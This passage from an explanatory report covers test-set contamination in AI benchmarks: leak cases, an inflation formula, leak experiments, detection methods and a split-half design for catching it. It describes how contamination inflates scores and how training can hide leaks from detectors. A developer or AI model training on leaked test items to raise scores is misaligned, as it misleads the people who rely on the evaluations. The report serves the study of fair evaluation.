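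They had also changed how they collected the answers between January and February. In January they typed many tweets into one long conversation, so earlier tweets could affect later answers. In February they used a program that opened a new conversation for each tweet. They couldn't repeat the queries, so they have no estimate of how much the scores vary by chance. The December scores come from another team's work.

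Results on a second set of tweets give even less support for leakage. The earlier team had also tested ChatGPT on P-Stance, which contains 2,157 test tweets about American politicians. If exposure had raised ChatGPT's scores, its P-Stance score should have risen too, but by February its macro-F score had risen by only 0.26 points. Aiyappa and colleagues write that their result can neither prove nor disprove leakage. Their stronger point is that nobody outside OpenAI could have settled the question, because OpenAI kept its training data secret and withdrew old versions of the model as it released new ones.

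### FrontierMath: access by contract

A developer can also get test data by paying for it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a collection of unpublished mathematics problems written by experts. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the project guarded the problems by having contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and telling them not to discuss problems by email or write them up in online tools such as Overleaf. Many of the contributors didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the project and would receive the problems.

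According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the statements and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would get only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems but can't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

The dispute began after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, the same day that the benchmark's paper first acknowledged the company's support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before that announcement. On LessWrong, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called the lack of openness a mistake and said the contract had barred Epoch AI from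 naming its funder. He added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. The thread also quotes Nat McAleese of OpenAI, who wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

Some commenters wanted the promise in writing, and one contributor asked how anybody would check it. Others objected that the promise left OpenAI free to choose between experimental models by their scores on the problems. McAleese denied that use, but only for o1 and o3.

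The problems that Epoch AI holds back allow a partial check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports which problems and solutions OpenAI had at that stage. In Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, OpenAI had all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, but neither the problems nor the solutions for the other 20. The table also includes an earlier model's results, taken from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

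| Model and tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

A model trained on the solutions should score higher in the middle column. Only the last row shows this pattern, and Epoch AI found neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro statistically significant. It concluded there was "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro.

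This is reassuring, but the check would work only if the two sets were equally hard. Both models did far better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never seen, which suggests that those problems are easier. An easier held-out set could hide an advantage OpenAI's models gained from access to the other problems. Comparing the gap with that of another company's model would help, because difficulty affects both companies' scores while access helps only OpenAI's.

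These results also come from a flawed version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. That access matters less for Tier 4 now that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model, because the test has little room left to separate the strongest models.

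### Chatbot Arena: access through the tested models

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for ranking models, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site therefore needs no commercial judge, but the prompts still reach companies because many of the tested models run on their developers' servers.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of these comparisons, or "battles", that its models took part in. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open models received 8.9%. Each prompt goes to two models, so two companies may receive the same prompt.

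A developer that serves its model through its own API can collect every prompt the model gets. If a third party hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on public data or request a 20% sample of its model's battles. Several of the site's policies widened this gap. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Developers could also test unreleased versions privately, and Meta was testing 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions of a model instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

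Old prompts are useful because users repeat them. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025. To estimate how much such data help, they fine-tuned three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively, so the win rate was 112% higher with 70% Arena data than with none. Adding Arena data slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

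The paper discloses that most of its authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. Arena, which runs the site, published a reply disputing several of the claims. It said that any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. It also said that open models account for 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%. The two figures differ mostly because the 8.8% figure covers only fully open models. Adding Singh and colleagues' figure for open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%.

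Arena's objection to the 112% figure is stronger. ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, while the site collects new prompts and human votes. Singh and colleagues answer this in part by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the site's rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model tuned on Arena data, which could learn to write answers that GPT-4o rates more highly than the site's users do.

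The experiment also doesn't show that any company trained on the prompts it received. Singh and colleagues think companies probably use these prompts, but they infer this from the value of a high ranking. Arena's reply doesn't settle the question because it doesn't discuss the prompts that companies collect through their own APIs.

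## Estimating how far contamination would distort the results

People outside a company can rarely find out whether it trained on a particular test set, but they can estimate how much the results would change if it had. Suppose a model would answer a share p of the items correctly without having seen any of them. Suppose also that a share f of the items were in its training data, and that it answers a share q of those correctly. Its score is then:

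observed accuracy = (1 − f)p + fq = p + f(q − p)

If p is 60%, f is 30% and q is 90%, the observed accuracy is 69%. In the running example, the model has seen 600 of the 2,000 items. It gets 540 of those and 840 of the other 1,400 right, for a total of 1,380 correct answers.

The inflation, f(q − p), can't exceed f(1 − p), because q can't exceed 100%. With 30% of the items leaked, a model whose true accuracy is 60% can gain at most 12 points, and one whose true accuracy is 95% can gain at most 1.5. Hard tests, on which models still score low, therefore leave the most room for distortion.

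The formula assumes that the leaked items are as difficult as the rest. If they aren't, q − p combines the difference in difficulty with the effect of the leak, which is why Epoch AI's comparison of shared and held-back FrontierMath problems was hard to interpret.

### How contamination can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A has never seen the items and scores 65%. Model B, the contaminated model above, scores 69%, four points higher than A, but would score five points lower than A on new questions. The ranking reverses once contamination inflates B's score by more than those five points. If B gains 30 points on leaked items, that happens when f exceeds one-sixth, meaning at least 334 of the 2,000 items have leaked.

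Statistical tests do not detect this. With 2,000 items, a four-point lead is about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), so the group would call the lead significant and name the wrong winner. Writing more items would reduce the chance variation but not the inflation.

If both models had seen the same 30% of the items and got 90% of them right, A would score 72.5% and B 69%. The order would still be correct, but the gap would shrink from 5 points to 3.5. Contamination distorts a comparison more when it affects one model more than the other. Sending a benchmark to a single company's judge creates this risk, because that company's later models are the most likely to benefit.

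### How much a model gains from seeing an item

The group can guess f from its own logs and the provider's terms. It can't observe q − p, so it has to take a figure from experiments in which researchers leaked test items on purpose.

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, used CodeT5+, a small model for programming code, to label functions as vulnerable to attack or not. For each of three public datasets, they trained one model on clean data and five more with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test set added. Leaking 20% raised the F1 score, a relative of macro-F that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. The gain then grew almost in a straight line with the share leaked, as the formula predicts. Dividing the gain by 0.2 gives a q − p of roughly 0.4 to 0.55. (This is only approximate, because F1 isn't a simple average over items.)

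That effect is very large, but the conditions strongly favoured memorisation. Each leaked item appeared ten times at the end of the model's training, in the format of the test and with its correct label.

Test items that reach a company through its logs may instead end up scattered through a much larger body of text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text, mixing in between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test set of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

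Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Even a single copy made nearly all the models much better at predicting the text of the solutions, although this didn't yet show in their scores.

The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so they attribute the gains to memorisation. The test somewhat favoured that conclusion, because models this small could hardly do any competition mathematics. The uncontaminated ones solved at most 0.04% of the reworded problems. A larger model might have learned something more general from the solutions.

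Schaeffer and colleagues also found that randomness in a model's output disrupts its recall of long answers. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for the others, and scores fell more for longer solutions. Contamination may therefore distort benchmarks with long answers less, but a judge that follows a rubric doesn't require a word-for-word match, so a model that has memorized half a reference answer can still get credit.

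In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) separated the effect of exposure from that of item difficulty. Each of 2,048 small programming tasks offers four possible values, and the correct one depends on an arbitrary private record. A model that hasn't seen the record can only guess, so it should score 25%. Singh split the tasks in half and trained two versions of each model, each on the records for a different half. Every task could serve as its own control because one version had seen its record and the other had not.

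Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model (Mistral 7B or Gemma 4 31B) and the programming language (SQL or Python). These gains are modest given that each record appeared 64 times in the training data, 32 times in each of two formats. They also depend on Singh's settings, including a factor that scales how strongly the added training affects the model.

Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gains on LeakScale, unlike those on MATH. The gains were still 2.8 to 5.6 points after Singh renamed the tables and fields in each task, probably because the model had to remember only a short fact, while a contaminated model in the MATH experiment had to recite a whole solution. The pharmacy benchmark is probably closer to LeakScale in this respect, because a model that remembers the link between metronidazole and the breakdown of warfarin can use it however the question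 is worded.

Later training can hide the effect of a leak and then bring it back. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four small open-weight models on another 25 billion tokens of general data. In one version of each, they mixed five copies of a mathematics test and a programming test into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end, the contaminated versions had lost nearly all their advantage.

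Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained all the models further on clean practice problems, as developers do before release. The contaminated version still scored more than 2 points higher in nearly every case, and up to 4 points higher. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, a smaller advantage also appeared on similar tests that had not leaked, so part of the gain was real ability.

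The table puts these results on the scale of the formula.

| Experiment | Exposure to each leaked item | Gain on leaked items (q − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Up to 10 copies in general training | Close to zero |
| Kocyigit and Yildirim | 5 copies, followed by clean training | Mostly 2 to 4 points |
| Singh | 64 examples in fine-tuning | 3 to 11 points |
| Evertz and colleagues | 10 passes in fine-tuning | Roughly 40 to 55 points of F1 |
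| Schaeffer and colleagues | 100 copies or more in general training | Close to the maximum possible |

In the earlier example, about 65% of the group's pharmacy items entered a provider's training data, mostly once or twice each. If a later model gained 2 to 4 points on those items, its overall score would rise by roughly 1.3 to 2.6 points, which could reorder only models whose scores were already close. If the provider instead fine-tuned the model on those items until it answered them all correctly, a score that should have been 60% would become 86%. So how a provider uses its logs matters much more than whether a given item is in them.

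Both figures are extrapolations, because neither Schaeffer and colleagues nor Kocyigit and Yildirim tested models with more than 4 billion parameters. Commercial models are far larger and may retain more from a single copy.

### What a model could learn from different prompts

The gain also depends on which parts of an item have leaked. Machine translation allows a clean comparison because the source sentence corresponds to the question and the human translation to the reference answer. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) leaked the source sentence, the human translation or both to models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They measured the effect in BLEU, which scores overlap with the human translation from 0 to 100.

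Leaking the source sentences together with their translations raised scores by up to 30 BLEU points in the larger model and about 9 in the smaller one. Leaking only the source sentences had small and inconsistent effects, and leaking 100 copies had no more effect than leaking one. The models also improved about as much on a clean test from the following year, so this leak hardly distorted the results.

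The inflation also depended on layout. It was smaller when the sentence and its translation appeared as separate pieces of text than when they appeared together in the format of the test, but still larger than when the translation appeared alone.

Results on programming tasks are similar. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of two models, LLaMA and StarCoder, on items from their published training data with their scores on altered versions of those items. Exposure to matched input-output pairs raised scores by about 6% to 22%, while exposure to only the inputs, only the outputs, or both unpaired had no significant effect.

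Results for labelling tasks are less clear. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch with leaked test data. On a reading test, the F1 score rose from 9.1 to 9.8 when only the texts had leaked, and to 11.5 when the questions and answers had leaked as well. On film reviews that the model had to label positive or negative, leaking the texts alone raised accuracy from 48.3% to 54.9%, but leaking the labels as well raised it only to 51.0%. Guessing gives about 50%, so these models could barely do the task, and the film-review result is weak evidence about modern annotators.

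A judge prompt with a reference answer contains a matched pair, the kind of leak that distorted results the most in these experiments. Its layout differs from the test's because instructions, a rubric and a candidate answer surround the pair. Judging by the translation results, this should weaken the effect without removing it. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) attributes the inflated scores of the translation model Bloomz to memorisation of the target text. Even when Bloomz translated from two languages it doesn't support, it reproduced enough of some reference translations to outscore Llama.

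Unlike a reference answer, the rubric lists every point that earns credit, so a developer could use it to reward a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The judge's grades would also be useful, since ten graded answers to the same question show which ones are better. None of the experiments above trained a model on rubrics or grades, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Whether questions without answers are enough

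Balloccu and colleagues argue that test prompts help training even without labels, but the two earlier papers they rely on only partly support this claim.

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) gave RoBERTa, an early language model, extra training on a task's unlabelled texts before the usual training on labels. The extra step raised scores on eight tasks by 0.5 to 4.4 points. The texts came from the training portion of each dataset and the scores from the test portion, so the model had become better at new items. In the formula, p had risen and f was still zero. Balloccu and colleagues complain that companies that receive such texts may gain an advantage over those that don't, but the higher score is accurate.

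*Don't Stop Pretraining?* (Shi and Lipani, 2023) found that this method is unreliable. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, extra training on the plain texts lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 67.3% to 50.7%. When the texts were put into a prompt template with a label filled in, accuracy rose to 75.6%, and on another task the template method gained 20.1 points. Most of the labels were predicted by a model, which is why Balloccu and colleagues could write that the template method works without showing the correct labels, but that model had first learned from a small set of correct ones.

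A log of an ordinary evaluation resembles this data fairly closely, because it contains the question, the instructions and the model's answer. But RoBERTa is a poor guide to current models, because it had at most 355 million parameters, learned by filling in missing words, and needed separate training for each task.

The closest modern equivalent is reinforcement learning on questions without reference answers. In *TTRL* (2025), a model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. The experiments trained directly on questions from well-known benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and GPQA. A developer who had only the pharmacy questions could train a model on them in the same way.

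Training a model on its own majority-vote answers works best where the model already tends to be right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways the vote can fail. The model's most common answer may be wrong, in which case training can reinforce the mistake, or a small sample may not show which answer is most common. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that brief reinforcement learning on benchmark questions raised scores no more than the same training on clean questions. Most of the inflation in those experiments came from supervised fine-tuning.

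Balloccu and colleagues' argument therefore still holds for current training, but in a weaker form. Questions without answers can help a developer, but mostly by improving the model at that kind of task. They become as harmful as a full leak if a person or a stronger model supplies the answers.

| What the provider receives | What a model could learn from it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | The topic and style of the test | Little or no inflation in translation and programming |
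| Question with instructions, plus the model's own answer | The format of the task, and greater consistency in answers it already tends to give | Up to 20 points in a small early model that also had some correct labels; no extra gain from short reinforcement learning |
| Judge prompt with reference answer and rubric | The correct answer and the points that earn credit | Up to 30 BLEU points in translation and about 6% to 22% in programming for matched pairs; no direct test of rubrics |

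### How memorised labels mislead annotation studies

Contamination can distort annotation even when nobody is comparing models. Researchers usually test a model on texts that people have already labelled, then use it to annotate a much larger collection. If the model has memorised some of those labels, it will be less accurate on the new texts than it was in the test.

Before using a model to label the 50,000 newspaper articles about a new tax, the researchers might check it on a public dataset of similar articles, half of which were in its training data with their labels. If the model gets 95% of that half right and 75% of the other half, it scores 85%, and the researchers expect about 7,500 wrong labels among the 50,000 articles. They would actually get about 12,500, because none of the new articles were in the training data.

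The error can carry through to the study's main finding. Suppose 30% of the articles really oppose the tax, and the model is right 75% of the time for both opposing and other articles. It will mark 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 40%, as opposing. If a is the annotator's accuracy, researchers can correct for its mistakes with this formula:

true share = (observed share − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

The formula returns 30% with the real accuracy of 75%, but about 36% with the inflated 85%. The researchers would report too much opposition to the tax while believing they had corrected for the annotator's errors.

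The vulnerability experiment is an example of this, since CodeT5+ was assigning labels to code. When a fifth of the test set was leaked, its F1 score rose by about a tenth of a point, and nothing suggests that it would have kept this advantage on new code. However, models don't necessarily memorise public datasets. Evertz and colleagues also probed seven larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found no sign that any had memorised PrimeVul, one of the three datasets, although it comes from well-known public projects.

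Researchers can also cause contamination themselves if they send a provider labelled articles as worked examples, under terms that allow training on them, and later test the provider's next model against the same labels.

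## Testing whether a model has been trained on the test set

In those experiments the researchers leaked the items themselves, so they knew which ones had leaked. Anyone checking a finished model usually can't search its training data and has to look for traces of the test set in the model's output. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding et al., 2024) reviews more than 50 detection methods and sorts many of them by the access they need. Some need only the text a model writes, which any API supplies, while others need the probabilities behind that text or the model's weights.

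### Completing an item from its first half

The simplest test gives the model the start of a test item and asks for the rest. A continuation that matches the original too closely to be a guess suggests that the model has seen the item. In one version that Ravaut and colleagues describe, the prompt also names the dataset, and GPT-4 checks the continuations for near-exact matches. This method identified contaminated datasets with 92% to 100% accuracy. Another version hides one answer option of a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. On MMLU, OpenAI's models reproduced the hidden option exactly more than half the time.

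Completion tests need only the model's output, but a model can often produce an obvious continuation without having seen the test item. Given "A patient who takes warfarin needs an antibiotic, and the doctor has prescribed", a model might well write "metronidazole" because textbooks cover the interaction. Matches in arbitrary details, such as the exact wording of a whole sentence, are stronger evidence that the model was trained on the test set.

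In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) measured how well such tests work. They trained four open-weight models on 300 questions from MMLU or HellaSwag (a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text) and kept another 300 as controls. One test showed the model only the last seven words of each question and counted a correct answer as a sign of leakage. Its F1 scores were between 51 and 71 out of 100. Labeling every question as leaked would have scored 67, so this test was close to useless.

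Asking the models to write out the answer options worked much better, with F1 scores of 82 to 88 on MMLU and 96 to 100 on HellaSwag. But the models had been trained on the leaked questions ten times, which makes memorisation far more likely than a single pass does.

Completion tests can also succeed on commercial models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5, which had the reference fixes, spent up to 15 turns per task trying different prompts on three other models. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the correct code change with its line numbers. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much in its prompts. This was an easy case, though, because the bugs and their fixes had been public for years. A model could reproduce much less of a private benchmark that had only passed through a judge's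 logs.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long random code, that benchmark creators put in their files so that model developers can find those files and remove them before training. Evaluators can also use it to test for contamination with only the model's output, since a model that can reproduce the code must have learned it from text that contained it.

The best-known canary belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on LessWrong, lists GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and three Claude models among the models in which canaries have turned up. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data, because Gemini recited a canary.

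That conclusion is too strong, because people also include the code in blog posts about evaluation, and Google removes test questions by other methods that ignore canaries. A Gemini model could therefore reproduce the code without having been trained on any test items. Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic states in that model's system card that it drops documents containing the BIG-bench canary.

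A model's failure to recite a canary shows even less about whether it was trained on the test set. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canaries work only if developers know about them and respect them. A developer who wanted a higher score could delete the canary and keep the questions.

A private canary would be easier to interpret. The group in the running example could invent a code and put it in every judge prompt. The code would exist nowhere else, so a later model that completed it from its first half would almost certainly have learned it from the judge's logs. The provider would also receive the code 20,000 times. If it trained on a random tenth of its requests, the training data would contain about 2,000 copies of the code but on average only one of each item, so the model might reproduce the code even if it couldn't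 reproduce any of the questions. This fails if the provider removes repeated text before training. The group could also add the BIG-bench canary, which a cooperative provider's filters would already recognise.

### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text. Membership inference uses these probabilities to estimate whether a text was in the training data. A popular method, Min-K% Prob, takes the 20% of tokens in the text with the lowest probabilities and averages their log probabilities. Most texts outside the training data contain a few words that the model gives a very low probability, so a high average suggests that the model was trained on the text.

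Researchers usually report the accuracy of such methods as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. Min-K% Prob reached 72% on a standard test, but Ravaut and colleagues cite several papers that cast doubt on results of this kind. The seen texts are often older than the unseen ones, and a classifier that only counts words can tell the two apart without using the language model. When researchers removed the difference in age, most methods scored below 60%. Detection is difficult partly because models typically train on each text only once among a huge number of others, and because many "unseen" texts share long phrases with seen ones.

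Programming benchmarks offer an extra clue, because a model that has seen a problem in training tends to write code that passes all its tests. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined this clue with probabilities and with the similarity between the model's code and the reference solution. This method found over 65% of 108 problems known to be in the training data of the model StarCoder. An earlier method that used only probabilities was right just 40% to 50% of the time.

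### Shuffled answer options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question is mostly arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the question should have little preference for the published order. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, by Ni, Kong and colleagues, calculates the probability of the question under every order and treats a leak as suspected if one order is far more likely than the rest. Of the 35 open-weight models tested, those in the Qwen family showed the most leakage.

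Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, so the published order will come first for about one unseen question in 24 by chance. Some orders are also more natural than others, such as numbers from smallest to largest, which causes further false alarms. In Hidayat and colleagues' experiment, this test had F1 scores between 78 and 96. A version that compares only two options at a time needs less computation and did about as well or better in most cases.

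A related test shuffles the items of a whole dataset, because a model trained on the published file may assign the original order a higher probability. Neither test would help the pharmacy group, because its questions have no answer options and the judge receives them in whatever order the requests are sent.

### Freshly written items

Another approach compares a model's score on the old items with its score on new ones that nobody has published or sent anywhere. It needs only the model's answers, and it directly measures how much the old score is inflated. But the new items have to be exactly as hard as the old ones.

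*Section 6*, a summary of the capability results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that most question-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, were in the training data. But every model scored higher on new variants of the questions than on the originals. Anthropic took this as a sign that memorisation had little effect, though the variants could also have been easier, as with the held-back FrontierMath problems.

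Rewording old items is a poor substitute for writing new ones. In Singh's experiment, most of the gain remained after rewording, so a contaminated model could score equally well on both versions and go undetected.

### Why these tests work poorly on commercial models

Tests based on probabilities are often impossible to run on commercial models. Min-K% Prob, for example, needs the probabilities that the model assigns to the text of the test item. Some interfaces from OpenAI and Google return probabilities only for text that the model generates, and other providers return none.

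Tests that ask a commercial model to recite benchmark items can miss contamination. Developers train these models to answer as assistants and to avoid reproducing their training data, and providers can also filter long quotations from the output, so a model may fail to complete an item it has memorised. Each completion test also exposes part of a benchmark item to the provider.

Many contamination tests, including those run by developers, miss paraphrased test questions. Anthropic searched the training data of Claude Opus 4.5 for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and removed matches, but reworded questions and solutions got through. The company noticed because, on one problem, the model wrote a sum that comes to 60,671 and immediately afterwards gave the correct answer, 237. A correct answer after wrong reasoning is a useful clue to contamination, but only for someone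 who reads the reasoning, and commercial models often show only a summary of it.

A recent attempt to get around these obstacles shows how large they are. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) found that a few examples from the same dataset usually make a model more confident about an unseen text, but can make it less confident about a memorised one. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapted this finding to models that return only text. The method compares a model's next-token predictions with and without the examples, and counts how often the examples turn a wrong prediction into a right one or the reverse. On 11 open-weight base models with known training data, it separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 95%.

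The method then failed on all five recent models tested through APIs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and they produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi-K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that had probably leaked scored about the same as datasets from 2026. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict so much ordinary text correctly that the examples can do little to change their predictions. The method also requires the user to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow on newer models.

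### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, are even harder to test. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* evaluates ten detection methods on six mathematics and science benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions of each benchmark, along with worked solutions from a stronger model. At first, some detectors could tell the questions used in training from the rest. The best had an average AUROC of 89%, and Min-K% Prob had 75%.

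A short period of reinforcement learning on clean questions cut these figures to 80% and 61%, and further training brought Min-K% Prob almost to chance. The contaminated model still averaged 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model trained the same way without the leak. Detection weakened mainly because of clipping, a common rule that limits how far any one answer can shift the model during training. Without clipping, a simple probability-based detector lost 2 points of AUROC instead of 14. Developers use this kind of training for other reasons, so they can hide a leak without meaning to.

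In a second experiment, the researchers contaminated four finished reasoning models as the last training step. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but most detectors did little better than guessing. The models had become more confident about the half of the questions they were trained on, but also, by a similar margin, about the half they had never seen. They seem to have learned how to solve problems of that type, in addition to any particular answers, so methods that compare the two halves find little difference.

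### A test to plan in advance

All these methods try to work out after the fact what happened to the data. A group that hasn't yet sent its benchmark to a judge can do better by sending only a random half. The half it keeps takes the place of a freshly written comparison set, and because the split is random, the two halves differ in difficulty only by chance. The design resembles Singh's, except that the provider controls whether any training takes place.

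For the 2,000 pharmacy items, the steps are as follows.

1. Within each topic, assign half of the items at random to be sent and half to be kept. Save the list with a date.
2. Let the commercial judge grade answers to the 1,000 sent items only. Grade the kept items with a local judge.
3. Keep the other 1,000 items away from that provider entirely, which also means not testing its current models on them.
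4. When the provider releases a new model, run it once on all 2,000 items and have the same local judge grade both halves. With different judges, a difference in strictness could look like contamination.
5. Subtract the score on the kept half from the score on the sent half.

The new model's training must have continued after the judging took place, which a release date alone doesn't show.

If the model's accuracy is p and each half has n items, the standard error of the difference is:

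standard error = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With p near 60% and n at 1,000, the standard error of the difference is √(0.48 / 1,000), or about 2.2 points. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 6 points.

Contamination may not produce a difference that large. The table uses the earlier example's assumption that about 65% of the sent items enter the training data, and it applies gains from the range in the previous section.

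| Gain on items in the training data | Expected difference between halves | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.3 points | 9% |
| 4 points | 2.6 points | 22% |
| 11 points | 7 points | 90% |
| 40 points (every leaked item correct) | 26 points | Nearly 100% |

The test would almost certainly detect that a provider had fine-tuned its model on the benchmark, but it would usually miss benchmark items scattered through general training data by way of the provider's logs. Detecting a 2.6-point difference 80% of the time would require about 5,600 items in each half, more than most groups could write.

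The group can detect a smaller difference with the same items by using results from other companies' models. If those models also do better on the sent half, that half is probably just easier, and the group can adjust for this item by item. If the share of other models that answer an item correctly has a correlation of 0.6 with whether the new model does, the adjustment cuts the standard error by a fifth, and the group has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points.

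### Reading the result

A significant difference is strong evidence that sending the items raised the score, because the items sent were chosen at random. It doesn't show whether the provider trained on the items or used them to choose between versions of the model. In either case, the kept half gives the better estimate of the model's ability. About one clean model in 20 will also show a significant difference by chance, so a group that checks several models should set a stricter threshold.

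A null result is harder to use. If the sent half comes out 1 point ahead, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.3 to 5.3 points. The group can rule out a large advantage for the sent items, but not a smaller one that would reorder two closely matched models. It also can't conclude that the provider didn't train on the sent items, because this test addresses only whether seeing an item changed the score, which Singh distinguishes from whether the model saw it.

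Contamination that raises scores on both halves equally doesn't show up either. This may happen if the textbook passages behind the questions were already in the training data. Learning can also spread from the sent half to the kept half, as the reasoning-model results suggest. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on duplicates of some benchmark items improves performance on others from the same benchmark. The difference between halves would then understate how much the leak had raised the overall score. A null result for one model also doesn't rule out contamination in the next, since the provider may still have the logs and could train on them.

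The test fails if the tested model's provider has already received both halves with their reference answers, because contamination can then raise both scores by 20 points and leave no difference between them. This can easily happen when one company supplies both the judge and a tested model, since the tested model has to be given every question. If the provider has received only the questions from the kept half, the comparison still measures what the reference answers and rubrics add, but not the full effect of exposure. Running the test also sends the provider all 2,000 questions, so the group gets only one uncontaminated comparison per provider unless it can do the run under zero data retention.

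## Choosing a judge that is not related to the tested model or trained on the test

A judge can distort results even if no test item leaks. Developers often train new models on a stronger model's answers, and the new model picks up the stronger model's style as well as its knowledge. If the stronger model or a closely related model later serves as the judge, it may score the new model higher because their styles are similar. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this bias. A private test set and zero data retention don't prevent it, because it comes from what the models learned before the test.

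The teacher is the model that wrote the training answers, and the student is the model trained on them. A judge can be related to the teacher in three ways. It can be the same model. One of the two can have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs. Or both can belong to one family, such as two versions of GPT, which share much of their design and training data.

### The preference leakage experiment

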